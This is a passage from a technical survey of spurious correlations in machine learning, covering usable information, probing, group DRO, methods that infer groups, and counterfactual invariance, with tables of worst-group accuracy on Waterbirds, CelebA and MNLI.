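Using the label as the baseline makes the two kinds of representation easy to tell apart, particularly on balanced data. The following values assume a probe that can decode both the label and the background.

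| Representation | Biased data, no baseline | Biased data, label as baseline | Balanced data, label as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds only the label | 0.71 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Holds only the background | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |

The baseline also has to be in a form that the probe can use. If the baseline is the raw pixels of the bird and the probe is linear, a later layer will appear to add a lot of information even if it only makes the shape of the same bird easier to read. *Data Checklist* notes that a computed feature often has more usable information than the input it came from. A positive result therefore means that the representation contains either new information or information that has become more accessible, and a linear probe can't distinguish between them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies conditional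 usable information to comparisons between representations, and similarly notes that highly nonlinear codes can hold a lot of information in total but little that a given predictor can use.

### Usable information and shortcuts

Usable information depends on how hard each cue is for a particular family of models to use, so it can explain why networks prefer one of two perfectly reliable cues, which measures based on ordinary information cannot. *Beyond Distribution Shift* uses usable information to divide spurious features into harmful and benign ones. A spurious feature is harmful to a model if breaking its correlation with the label in the training data makes the label harder for that model to predict. A white patch whose position reveals the label is harmful to a network that is sensitive to position, but benign to one that treats an image as an unordered set of patches.

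Usable information can measure this difficulty for single examples:

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g(y) + log₂ g′(y|x)

where g is a model trained without the input and g′ is one trained with it. In Waterbirds, g would give "waterbird" a probability of 0.23, the share of waterbirds in the training data. If g′ gives a waterbird on water a probability of 0.9, the example has 2.0 usable bits. If it gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1, the example has −1.2 bits, because seeing the picture made the prediction worse. Averaging over all examples gives the usable information in the dataset.

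The experiments mostly use a simpler measure, prediction depth. At each layer, the researchers classify an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar representations. The prediction depth is the layer after which this classification no longer changes. Under some assumptions, they prove that if adding a spurious feature to a dataset lowers the average prediction depth, it also raises the information usable by the family of image networks they study.

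The researchers then joined pairs of images, as in the Dominoes data described earlier. The cue image and the core image both predicted the label perfectly in training, and they blanked out the cue for testing. The average prediction depth of each dataset by itself is in brackets.

| Cue | Core | Accuracy with the cue blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
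| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

With two classes, guessing would give 50%. The networks used the core image whenever it was easier than the cue, and otherwise relied largely or entirely on the cue. The high scores also show that blanking out half of the image does not by itself confuse a network. The last row is less clear, because accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

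In the paper's other experiments, harmful cues produced an unusually large number of images with a low prediction depth within two passes through the training data. The method can therefore warn of such cues with little compute. But a legitimate feature that is easy to learn would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to examine what the early layers have learned.

### Encoded information and used information

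All the measures of representations so far concern what a network encodes. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* includes a simple demonstration that this differs from what the network uses. The researchers trained a network to recognize hair colour in CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender, then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer on data resampled to balance the classes. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and average accuracy over the four groups by 8.

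The representation did not change, so its conditional entropy, its mutual information with gender and every probe's accuracy did not change either. Therefore, no measure of the representation alone can predict worst-group accuracy. Other results in the paper show how far such measures can diverge from worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, the training method of Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The penalty is the one based on I(T′;A|Y).

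| Training method | Estimated I(T′;A\|Y) for gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.435 | 53.2% |
| Standard with penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% |

Group DRO barely changed how much the representation encoded about gender, but it improved the worst group more than the penalty did. The penalty still helped in both cases, so encoded information does matter. The last layer is less able to rely on a cue that earlier layers have removed. The paper bases its objection to accuracy-based measures on the retraining result. That objection is fair if the features will be reused in another model, but the improvement in accuracy is what matters to someone deploying the retrained model on the same task.

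Used information is also easier to measure. If Ŷ is the label the model predicts, I(Ŷ;A|Y) is the information its predictions carry about the background A beyond the true label Y. Each variable has only a few values, so a table of counts is enough to estimate this quantity, without the problems of bins and continuous variables. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when the background matches the label and 70% of the time when it doesn't, on data with equal groups. Then I(Ŷ;A|Y) is 0.12 bits, even if the representation stores the whole bit about the background. If the last layer ignores the background, it is 0.

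This measure can miss a model's dependence on the background if the background changes the model's probabilities but not its most likely label. It can also be positive for a model that never uses the background, for instance if birds photographed over water are farther from the camera. Comparing predictions on the same picture with different backgrounds avoids the second problem but requires edited images.

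### When the probe learns a shortcut

A probe is a classifier trained on examples, so it can rely on shortcut cues of its own. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how often this happens with linear probes on a standard image network. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they used 50 training images that contained the concept and 50 that did not.

1. They trained an ordinary probe for the concept.
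2. They collected images without a horse that the probe mistook for images with one.
3. They trained a second probe with these mistakes as its positive examples, so that it never saw a horse.
4. They tested both probes on new images with and without horses.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the probes trained without examples of the concept were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects found in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

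The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features. Part of the similarity comes from the method, though, because they used the first probe to choose the examples for the second. Some of the mistakes may also be reasonable. A probe that mistakes a cow for a horse may be responding to the legs and coat, which are part of what a horse looks like, unlike a fence or a field. The experiment is stronger as evidence that accuracy doesn't prove what a probe detects than as a measure of how much each probe depends on context. The sample was also so small relative to the size of the representation that every ordinary probe separated its training images perfectly. Probes that took account of where an object appeared in the image generally matched their concepts better.

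A probe for "water background" trained on biased data may detect waterbirds instead. If so, erasing the direction it found would remove the core feature and leave the background feature in place.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for single units. In its hypothetical example, a translation model is trained on data in which all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One unit is active whenever the model produces a masculine word in Spanish. If the unit detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, and if it detects men, the model is translating correctly. Both descriptions fit the training data equally well. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that an interpretation should hold for inputs unlike those used to find it. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using a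 model's activity on chat conversations, and that failed to generalize to ordinary web text.

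## Standing in for the ideal distribution with labelled groups

Nobody can sample from the ideal distribution, but a researcher who suspects a particular cue can approximate it for that cue. The researcher labels the cue in every training example, groups the examples by label and cue, and reweights the groups. Zhou and colleagues call groups clean if each contains a single combination of label and attribute. If the labelled cue is the only spurious attribute, weighting clean groups equally reproduces the ideal distribution.

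### Equal weights on MNLI

For the MNLI training set, Sagawa and colleagues define the attribute as whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The group sizes below come from Zhou and colleagues' counts for the 206,175 training examples.

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 11,303 | 1,533 | 1,998 | 14,834 |
| No negation word | 57,605 | 67,335 | 66,401 | 191,341 |

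Contradictions make up 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word and 30% of the rest. Even so, the mutual information between negation and label is only about 0.04 bits, compared with 0.54 bits between background and label in Waterbirds. A negation word greatly reduces the uncertainty about the label, from 1.58 to 1.03 bits, but only 7% of the hypotheses contain one.

Average accuracy hides the effect in the same way. Suppose a classifier labels every example whose hypothesis contains a negation word as a contradiction and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy on the training set is 98.3%, even though it misclassifies every example in two of the six groups.

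Equal weighting gives each group a sixth of the total weight. Each entailment example with a negation word then counts 22 times as much as before, and each one without a negation word counts half as much. The weighted share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word falls to a third, the same as among hypotheses without one, so negation and label are independent.

Equal weights also raise the share of hypotheses with a negation word from 7% to 50%, which isn't necessary for independence. One could keep the share at 7% and only equalize the three labels within each row of the table, which is close to the distribution that Puli and colleagues use. An entailment with a negation word would then count 3.2 times as much as before. By the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), an average with these milder weights is about as precise as an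 unweighted average over 191,000 examples, compared with 28,000 for equal group weights. But entailments with a negation word would still make up only 2.4% of the weighted data, so a network could do badly on them with little increase in its weighted loss.

Both schemes balance only the four listed words. "Not" isn't one of them, so a hypothesis whose only negation is "not" belongs to the second row. "Not" can therefore still predict contradiction after reweighting. Labelling more cues would multiply the groups and leave many empty.

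### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues tested equal weighting by drawing training examples from each group equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% under ordinary training to 88.0% on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. On MNLI, it fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, and they suspect this was because training overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

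Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model that minimizes

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

If a model's average loss is at most L in every group, its average loss is also at most L under any mixture of the groups. With clean groups, one of those mixtures is the ideal distribution, so the bound holds there without anyone having to choose the right weights in advance.

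The algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and updating the network.

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw a training example and compute the network's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network on this example, with a step proportional to its group's weight.
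5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one example from each group, the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the harder group would have 98% of the weight after ten such rounds. In practice, its loss falls as training gives it more weight, and its weight stops growing.

This fails if the network can memorize its training data. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to convergence with standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified almost every training image correctly, even in the worst group. Reweighting the groups had little effect because almost no loss remained in any of them, and both methods reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. Stopping training early raised group DRO to 88.3%, while ordinary training reached only 25.0%. On MNLI, early stopping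 gave 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ordinary training.

Small groups are also easier to overfit. In one Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on large weights, test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points below training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

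Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, tested the effect of a missing group by removing one combination of label and colour from a training set of coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% with ordinary training, 44.1% with group DRO and 59.6% with their own method. This method averages the representations in each group and uses the differences between these averages to find two directions, one that separates attributes within a class and one that separates classes within an attribute. Training then penalizes the final layer for relying on the attribute direction and rewards it for relying on the class direction.

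### When groups mix attributes

Clean groups require a label for the attribute on every training example, but researchers often have only a rough division, such as the source of each document. Zhou and colleagues use a small example to show how group weights can then fail. In terms of the earlier cow and camel pictures, the example has two groups of equal size, and half of the pictures in each show pasture.

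| | Share of cows on sand | Share of cows on pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Mixture with weight q on group 1 | q/2 | (1 + q)/2 |

The two shares in the last row differ by one half for every value of q, so no mixture makes animal and background independent. Their mutual information is 0.19 bits when the groups have equal weight and rises to 0.31 bits when either group has all the weight. Breaking the link between pasture and cows requires giving camels on pasture more weight in training. But these camels are all in group 2, which has twice as many camels on sand as on pasture, so raising the group's weight also strengthens the link between sand and camels.

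Weighting individual examples solves the problem. If each cow on sand and each camel on pasture counts three times, all four combinations become equally common. This requires a way to find those pictures without background labels. Zhou and colleagues' method, group-conditional DRO, looks for them using the network's losses. Within each group, it gives a weight of 1/β to the examples with the highest losses and a lower weight to the rest, in addition to the group's own weight. It raises the weight of a smaller fraction of examples in larger groups. The method assumes that a high loss identifies an exception to the shortcut, but mislabelled or difficult examples can have high losses too.

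### Experiments with clean and mixed groups

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on three tasks, each with both clean groups and groups that mix attributes. For CelebA and MNLI, they designed the mixed groups to conflict with one another.

In MNLI, one mixed group combined contradictions whose hypotheses contained "nobody" or "nothing" with examples of the other labels whose hypotheses contained "no" or "never". A second group combined contradictions containing "no" or "never" with examples of the other labels containing "nobody" or "nothing". A third contained all examples whose hypotheses had none of these words. Making "nobody" and "nothing" uninformative would require weighting each example in the second group about seven times as heavily as each example in the first. Making "no" and "never" uninformative would require roughly the inverse ratio.

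The third task was to classify tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The attribute was the dialect that an automatic classifier assigned to each tweet, and the mixed groups were just the four dialects. Group weights cannot change the proportion of labels within a dialect, so 60% of the tweets assigned to African American English are labelled "abusive" regardless of the weights, compared with 18% of those assigned to White-aligned English.

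The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on clean groups in the test set.

| Training method | Training groups | CelebA | MNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 40.1% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Clean | 86.8% | 67.0% | 55.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Mixed | 44.2% | 67.3% | 26.1% |
| Group DRO | Clean | 86.1% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO | Mixed | 42.9% | 69.7% | 35.2% |
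| Group DRO, capped weights | Mixed | 46.0% | 70.3% | 36.2% |
| Group-conditional DRO | Mixed | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% |

With mixed groups, group DRO did little better than ordinary training on CelebA and the tweets, and slightly worse on MNLI. Weighting individual examples recovered most of the benefit of clean groups, but its average accuracy was 89.3% on CelebA and 72.0% on the tweets, compared with 95.9% and 79.7% for ordinary training. On MNLI, with β = 0.2, example weighting raised the weight of about 2% of the hypotheses without a negation word and nearly 20% of those in each of the other two groups. The recorded weights show that it emphasized hypotheses that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, while group DRO concentrated on the large group without negation.

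On CelebA, the capped version of group DRO limits each group's weight to five times its share of the training data. Blond men make up 0.85% of that data, so their weight can reach at most 4.3%, compared with 25% under the ideal distribution. The capped version therefore cannot reach the ideal distribution even with clean groups, although some of the mixtures it allows make hair colour and gender independent. With clean groups, the capped and uncapped versions performed about equally well, which suggests that matching the ideal distribution exactly matters less than removing the correlation.

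The CelebA result also does not cleanly test the argument about mixtures. All the men in the first mixed group have dark hair, as do all the women in the second, so the correlation runs in opposite directions in the two groups and suitable weights can cancel it. If each picture in the second group counts 4.7 times as much as each picture in the first, 8% of the men and 8% of the women are blond, so gender does not predict hair colour. Group DRO failed even though this mixture exists. It chooses weights by loss, which need not lead to this mixture, and even there blond men would make up less than 2% of the weighted data.

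Zhou and colleagues also chose their final models by worst-group accuracy on clean validation groups. Their method therefore did not need clean groups for training, but it still used them to decide when to stop training and which settings to use.

### Accuracy and the information in the representation

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy in all these experiments but never estimated the conditional entropy in their definition. Worst-group accuracy can improve while the representation keeps all its spurious information, as the earlier experiment with a retrained last layer showed.

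In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with group DRO and reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy, but a linear classifier could still identify gender from the network's representation 92.5% of the time. The training counts suggest that hair colour alone would allow only about 58%, so the representation holds a great deal of information about gender beyond the label. When they froze the representation and trained a new final layer on the ordinary, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they obtained with a representation from ordinary training.

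The reverse experiment supports this. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) took networks trained in different ways and retrained only their final layers on balanced groups. After retraining, worst-group accuracy in one comparison was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90% for group DRO. The paper concludes that methods such as group DRO mainly improve the final layer rather than the learned features.

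Changing the representation directly has a different effect. Deng and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. Combined with group DRO, this lowered the accuracy of the gender classifier to 72.2% and raised the worst-group accuracy of the newly trained final layer to 64.1%. They point out that equal averages do not erase an attribute, because a classifier can use other differences between men and women.

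*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) comes closer to the information-theoretic definitions by estimating the mutual information between a representation and the attribute during training. Worst-group accuracy was much lower when this estimate was high, especially when it exceeded the estimated mutual information between the representation and the label. This relationship would not hold if only the final layer were retrained.

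### Groups inferred from a model's behaviour

Labelling an attribute on every example is expensive, and nobody can label a cue they haven't thought of. Several recent methods instead infer groups from a trained network's behaviour. The simplest signal is its mistakes, since a network that relies on a shortcut will mostly misclassify the examples where the shortcut suggests the wrong label.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work. Suppose the attribute matches the label in a fraction ρ of a two-class dataset, and the network's prediction matches the attribute except in a fraction ε of cases. The share of exceptions among the network's errors is then

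(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up 72% of the errors but only 5% of the data. If the network relies on the cue less consistently, with ε = 0.2, their share of the errors falls to 17%. Errors therefore identify the groups best when the network relies almost entirely on the cue.

Garg and colleagues' method sends correctly classified images of each class to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, trains a separate output for each, and can repeat the split. It reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA without any gender labels, and the hard branch for blond hair received 73% of the blond men. That branch could still contain more women than men, because blond women outnumber blond men by 16 to 1 in the training data, and even 5% of the women would outnumber the men there. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that class imbalance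 can cause this problem.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, identify exceptions by distance instead of by errors. They compute the average representation of each class and treat an example as an exception if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. They then average the mean of the exceptions and the mean of the other examples, with equal weight, to estimate where the centre of the class would be without the correlation. They rescale the representation to bring each example closer to its class's estimated centre, and retrain the final layer on equal numbers from both groups.

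In their simplified model of the data, this separates the groups exactly if

(2ρ − 1)² B⁴ > 1

where B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. If the cue matches the label 95% of the time, it has to be only slightly stronger than the core feature (B > 1.05). If it matches 60% of the time, it has to be more than twice as strong. The researchers accept that their method may not work for weaker biases.

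The following table compares recent worst-group accuracies. The figures for ordinary training and group DRO are those that Li and colleagues report.

| Method | Attribute labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% |
| Li and colleagues | No | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| Garg and colleagues | No | 88.0% | 86.1% | Not tested |
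| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because results depend heavily on the implementation. Park and colleagues list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, 13 points below the figure in the table. The larger pattern is more informative. Li and colleagues' method closes almost the whole gap between ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds and about 90% of it on CelebA, but only half of it on MNLI. This fits the limit they describe, since most MNLI examples contain no negation word, so the cue can't affect where they lie. But on a dataset of toxic comments, their method scored 79.5%, well above the 69.9% for group DRO with labels.

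Inferred groups can also be wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) replaced true group labels with automatically inferred ones for several correction methods, and accuracy generally fell. Some scores also fluctuated considerably, probably because the validation sets contained only two examples from each minority group. A group's accuracy could then only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing between models. MNLI's groups are much larger. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), which still uses the same six, lists 613 validation examples in the smallest, enough to estimate an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of about two percentage points.

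## What observed data cannot decide

Methods that infer groups from a network's mistakes assume that the network relies on the spurious feature. If the network has learned the core feature instead, the same methods push it towards the spurious one. The training data alone can't show which feature the network has learned.

### Swapping the names

Suppose an animal's shape and its background each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. Swapping the names "shape" and "background" leaves their joint distribution with the label unchanged. An algorithm given only this distribution has no basis for choosing one feature over the other.

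Observed data cannot determine which feature is spurious, even when one feature predicts the label better than the other. If the background is the better predictor and matches the label 95% of the time, an algorithm that gives less weight to the more reliable feature would work when the label records the animal, cow or camel. The same algorithm would fail if the label recorded the scenery, although the data could be identical in both cases.

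Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) make this argument precise in *ZIN*. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, so their invariant features play the role of core features here. Their training data mix examples from two environments, such as two collections of pictures, without recording which environment each example came from. In the example below, each picture shows one of two handwritten digits in one of two colours, and the label has two possible values.

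| | If shape is core | If colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature matches the label | 75% in both environments | 85% in both environments |
| Spurious feature matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 80% in one, 70% in the other |

Both processes give the same distribution when the environments are mixed equally. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two processes.

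Their theorem shows that, for any such mixture, another process produces the same distribution but has one of the original spurious features among its core features. When the spurious feature adds information about the label, a simple way to construct this process is to draw the whole input from its observed distribution, then draw the label using the observed probabilities for that input. The spurious feature then affects the label directly.

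The researchers also built both versions as image datasets. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Upweighting a simple network's mistakes | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
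| Inferring environments from a trained model | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training mostly followed colour in both datasets, and the method that infers environments mostly followed shape. Each did well on the dataset where the feature it followed was the core one. Someone who tested the inference method only on the first dataset, the usual Colored MNIST, might conclude that it can find core features without environment labels.

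Features in real images also differ in ways that a table of matches leaves out, such as how quickly a network learns them. But using those differences to decide which feature is spurious requires an assumption, such as that the simpler feature is the spurious one. This assumption is wrong for traffic lights, whose colour is a simple feature but not a spurious one.

### What extra information restores

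Environment labels distinguish the core feature from the spurious one because only the core feature has the same relationship to the label in both environments. The difference can be small. When shape is core and the colour is known, also knowing the environment reduces the uncertainty about the label by only 0.014 bits, from 0.610 to 0.595. When the shape is known instead, knowing the environment doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

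If nobody recorded the environments, other facts about each example may help, such as when or where someone took the picture. The method of Lin and colleagues uses these facts to sort examples into environments while it trains the model. The model minimizes

average loss + λ × sum over environments of (shared classifier's loss − loss of the best classifier for that environment)

and the sorting function tries to make the second term as large as possible. A representation that includes an unstable feature pays a penalty, because a classifier fitted to one environment can then beat the shared one.

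Under some technical assumptions, this identifies the core features if the extra facts Z meet two conditions:

- Given the core features, no way of sorting the examples by Z provides any further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some way of sorting by Z changes that feature's relationship to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are also necessary for their method. The first condition rules out sorting examples into environments by label or assigning each example freely, because either can make even a core feature look unstable. The method that infers environments from a trained model has this flaw because it gives each example its own weight.

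Checking the first condition requires knowing the core features, so even with the extra facts, someone has to argue from knowledge of the subject that time, place or another variable affects the label only through those features. This can be difficult, as in an experiment on predicting whether a person in a CelebA portrait is smiling, where the researchers made gender a misleading cue. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training, 67.3% when their method used seven other annotations, and 75.0% for invariant risk minimization with gender labels. But one of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which probably violates the first condition because smiling can raise the cheeks. The method helped anyway, which suggests that the conditions for exact identification are stricter than those for a useful improvement.

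### Independence conditions and causal direction

Counterfactual invariance might seem to avoid the problem, because it concerns what happens when someone changes a feature, not how often features occur together. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

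where X(a) is the input as it would have been with A set to a and everything else unchanged. A dataset almost never contains both versions of an example. The researchers therefore derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data, and these depend on how the data arose.

| Causal direction | Why A and the label are associated | Predictions must be independent of A |
|---|---|---|
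| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | Among examples with the same label |
| Input causes label | Common cause, no selection | Over the whole dataset |
| Input causes label | Selection, no common cause, and a purely spurious association | Among examples with the same label |

When the label is a product review's helpfulness votes, the input causes the label, since people vote after reading the text. If book reviewers are more upbeat and book buyers also vote more generously, product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. Selection occurs when the sentiment or the label affects which examples enter the dataset. A collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews could link genre to rating if only excellent horror films attract that many. The association is "purely spurious" if, given the attribute A and the parts of the input that A doesn't affect, the rest of the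 input gives no information about the label. This condition fails if enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews and readers find the extra detail helpful.

For photographs of animals, the label causes the input, because the animal was there before the picture. The right condition is therefore that the prediction Ŷ is independent of A within each label Y. This holds exactly when I(Ŷ;A|Y), the measure of used information discussed earlier, is zero.

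Choosing the wrong condition can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose that half of the pictures show cows and that the background matches the animal 95% of the time. A perfect classifier meets the within-label condition, because it gives all pictures of the same animal the same label. But it labels 95% of the pasture pictures and 5% of the sand pictures "cow", which violates independence over the whole dataset. A classifier that had to use "cow" equally often on both backgrounds could be right at most 55% of the time.

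The joint distribution of inputs and labels also doesn't reveal the causal direction, since drawing either one first can produce the same distribution. A researcher has to know how the data were generated. In MultiNLI, crowd workers were asked for a contradiction and then wrote one, so the label came first. Veitch and colleagues also treat whether a given association is spurious as "a problem-specific judgement". Using a film's genre to predict the sentiment of a review may be reasonable in one application and not in another.

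### Independence without invariance

Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* shows how little it guarantees, using an example with two binary variables. In terms of film reviews, suppose there are two directors and a classifier labels half of the reviews of each director's films positive, so its output is independent of the director. Each review belongs to one of four types, according to what the classifier would do if someone changed the director's name. For any λ between 0 and ½, the following shares fit the data.

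| Classifier's output | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Positive for either name | λ |
| Negative for either name | λ |
| Positive only with the first name | ½ − λ |
| Positive only with the second name | ½ − λ |

Changing the name has no effect on the prediction for a share 2λ of the reviews, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. At λ = 0, changing the name reverses every prediction, but the reversals in the two directions cancel in the totals. The "typical scene" task has this structure, because its label is statistically independent of the background but changes whenever the background does.

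The paper proves that no set of independence conditions bounds how often the output stays the same. Frequencies can supply a bound in particular cases. For example, if the classifier calls 90% of each director's reviews positive, the name can't matter for more than 20% of them. That bound depends on the outputs being lopsided, and balanced outputs have no comparable guarantee.

In almost all models with discrete variables, a function is exactly invariant to an attribute A only if it uses nothing that A affects. If A affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. The exceptions are models in which effects cancel exactly. Someone who wants an invariant predictor therefore usually needs to know which parts of the input A affects. The result doesn't rule out functions that are nearly invariant.

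Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their conditions does not guarantee invariance, but they report that enforcing the conditions worked well in their experiments on text. Any invariant model must meet the conditions, so a model that violates them is not invariant. Testing for violations on a finite sample is subject to the statistical difficulties described earlier.

### Association with the label and use by a model

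A simpler method, ranking features by how much they reveal about the label, does not reliably separate core features from spurious ones. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FiLoRA* on three datasets, one of film posters and plots labelled by genre and two of actors expressing emotions. They sorted annotated features into groups and marked their uses as core or spurious. Several of the 20 groups with the highest mutual information with the labels were mostly spurious. In one of the emotion datasets, the surface appearance of the video was more informative than small movements of the face.

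Another comparison tested how well core features alone and spurious features alone could distinguish the labels. On one measure there was little difference, and spurious features did better in a few cases. On the other, core features had a modest but consistent advantage. These results come from counting the kinds of feature mentioned in model-written instructions, so they are weak evidence of what trained networks represent. The main conclusion doesn't depend on them. In the noisy example with cows and camels, the background gives 0.71 bits of information about the label, while the shape gives only 0.53.

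One can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and running the model again, which supplies the counterfactual case that a dataset lacks. UNMASK, the automatic search by Ravuru and Srivastava described earlier, does this with several safeguards. Each association between a pattern and a label must recur in a separate part of the data. Before editing, the classifier must also predict the associated label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. After each edit, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

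In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no". But neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the criteria for using this pattern. The pattern is also a doubtful shortcut, because a sentence with "always" and one with "never" often contradict each other.

On sentiment, none of the 13 patterns tested with edits met the criteria. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that words associated with positive or negative reviews are what the task measures. The design of the edits also contributes to this result. To remove "delicious" and keep the review positive, the editor has to express the same opinion in another way, so a classifier that recognizes favourable language will give the same answer. The test therefore detects reliance on a pattern beyond what the pattern contributes to the label, and whoever checks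 the edits has to judge what that contribution is.

In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava note that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. When an example contained several patterns, the editor removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one.

The confirmed patterns can still be useful. On a dataset of toxic comments, the researchers used them to form groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with groups labelled by hand. The patterns covered all eight of the dataset's annotated identities except "male" and "female".

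### An audit with a testable part and a normative part

Deciding what belongs to the task is harder when the label is a human preference. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict outcomes such as upvotes for jokes and stories or the acceptance of academic papers. A model might predict upvotes from a story's quality, its length or the time of posting. One can test whether a feature's association with the label disappears when a suspected influence, such as length, is held constant. Their audit separates this test from the normative question of whether that influence is a legitimate part of what the community rewards.

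For the part that can be tested, the researchers first check that a feature's scores are meaningful. They then score copies of the texts with the words in random order, since a feature meant to measure argument or pacing shouldn't still predict the label once the words are shuffled. Other tests compare examples that match on the suspected influence. Where possible, the researchers also process all the examples in the same way. For instance, fan transcripts of comedy sketches contained traces of who had transcribed them, and transcribing every sketch with the same speech recognizer removed much of this difference.

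For the normative part, a language model classifies each feature as reflecting either the quality of the work or how the example was collected, selected or presented. A second model settles disagreements. Each decision must cite the test results so that others can dispute it.

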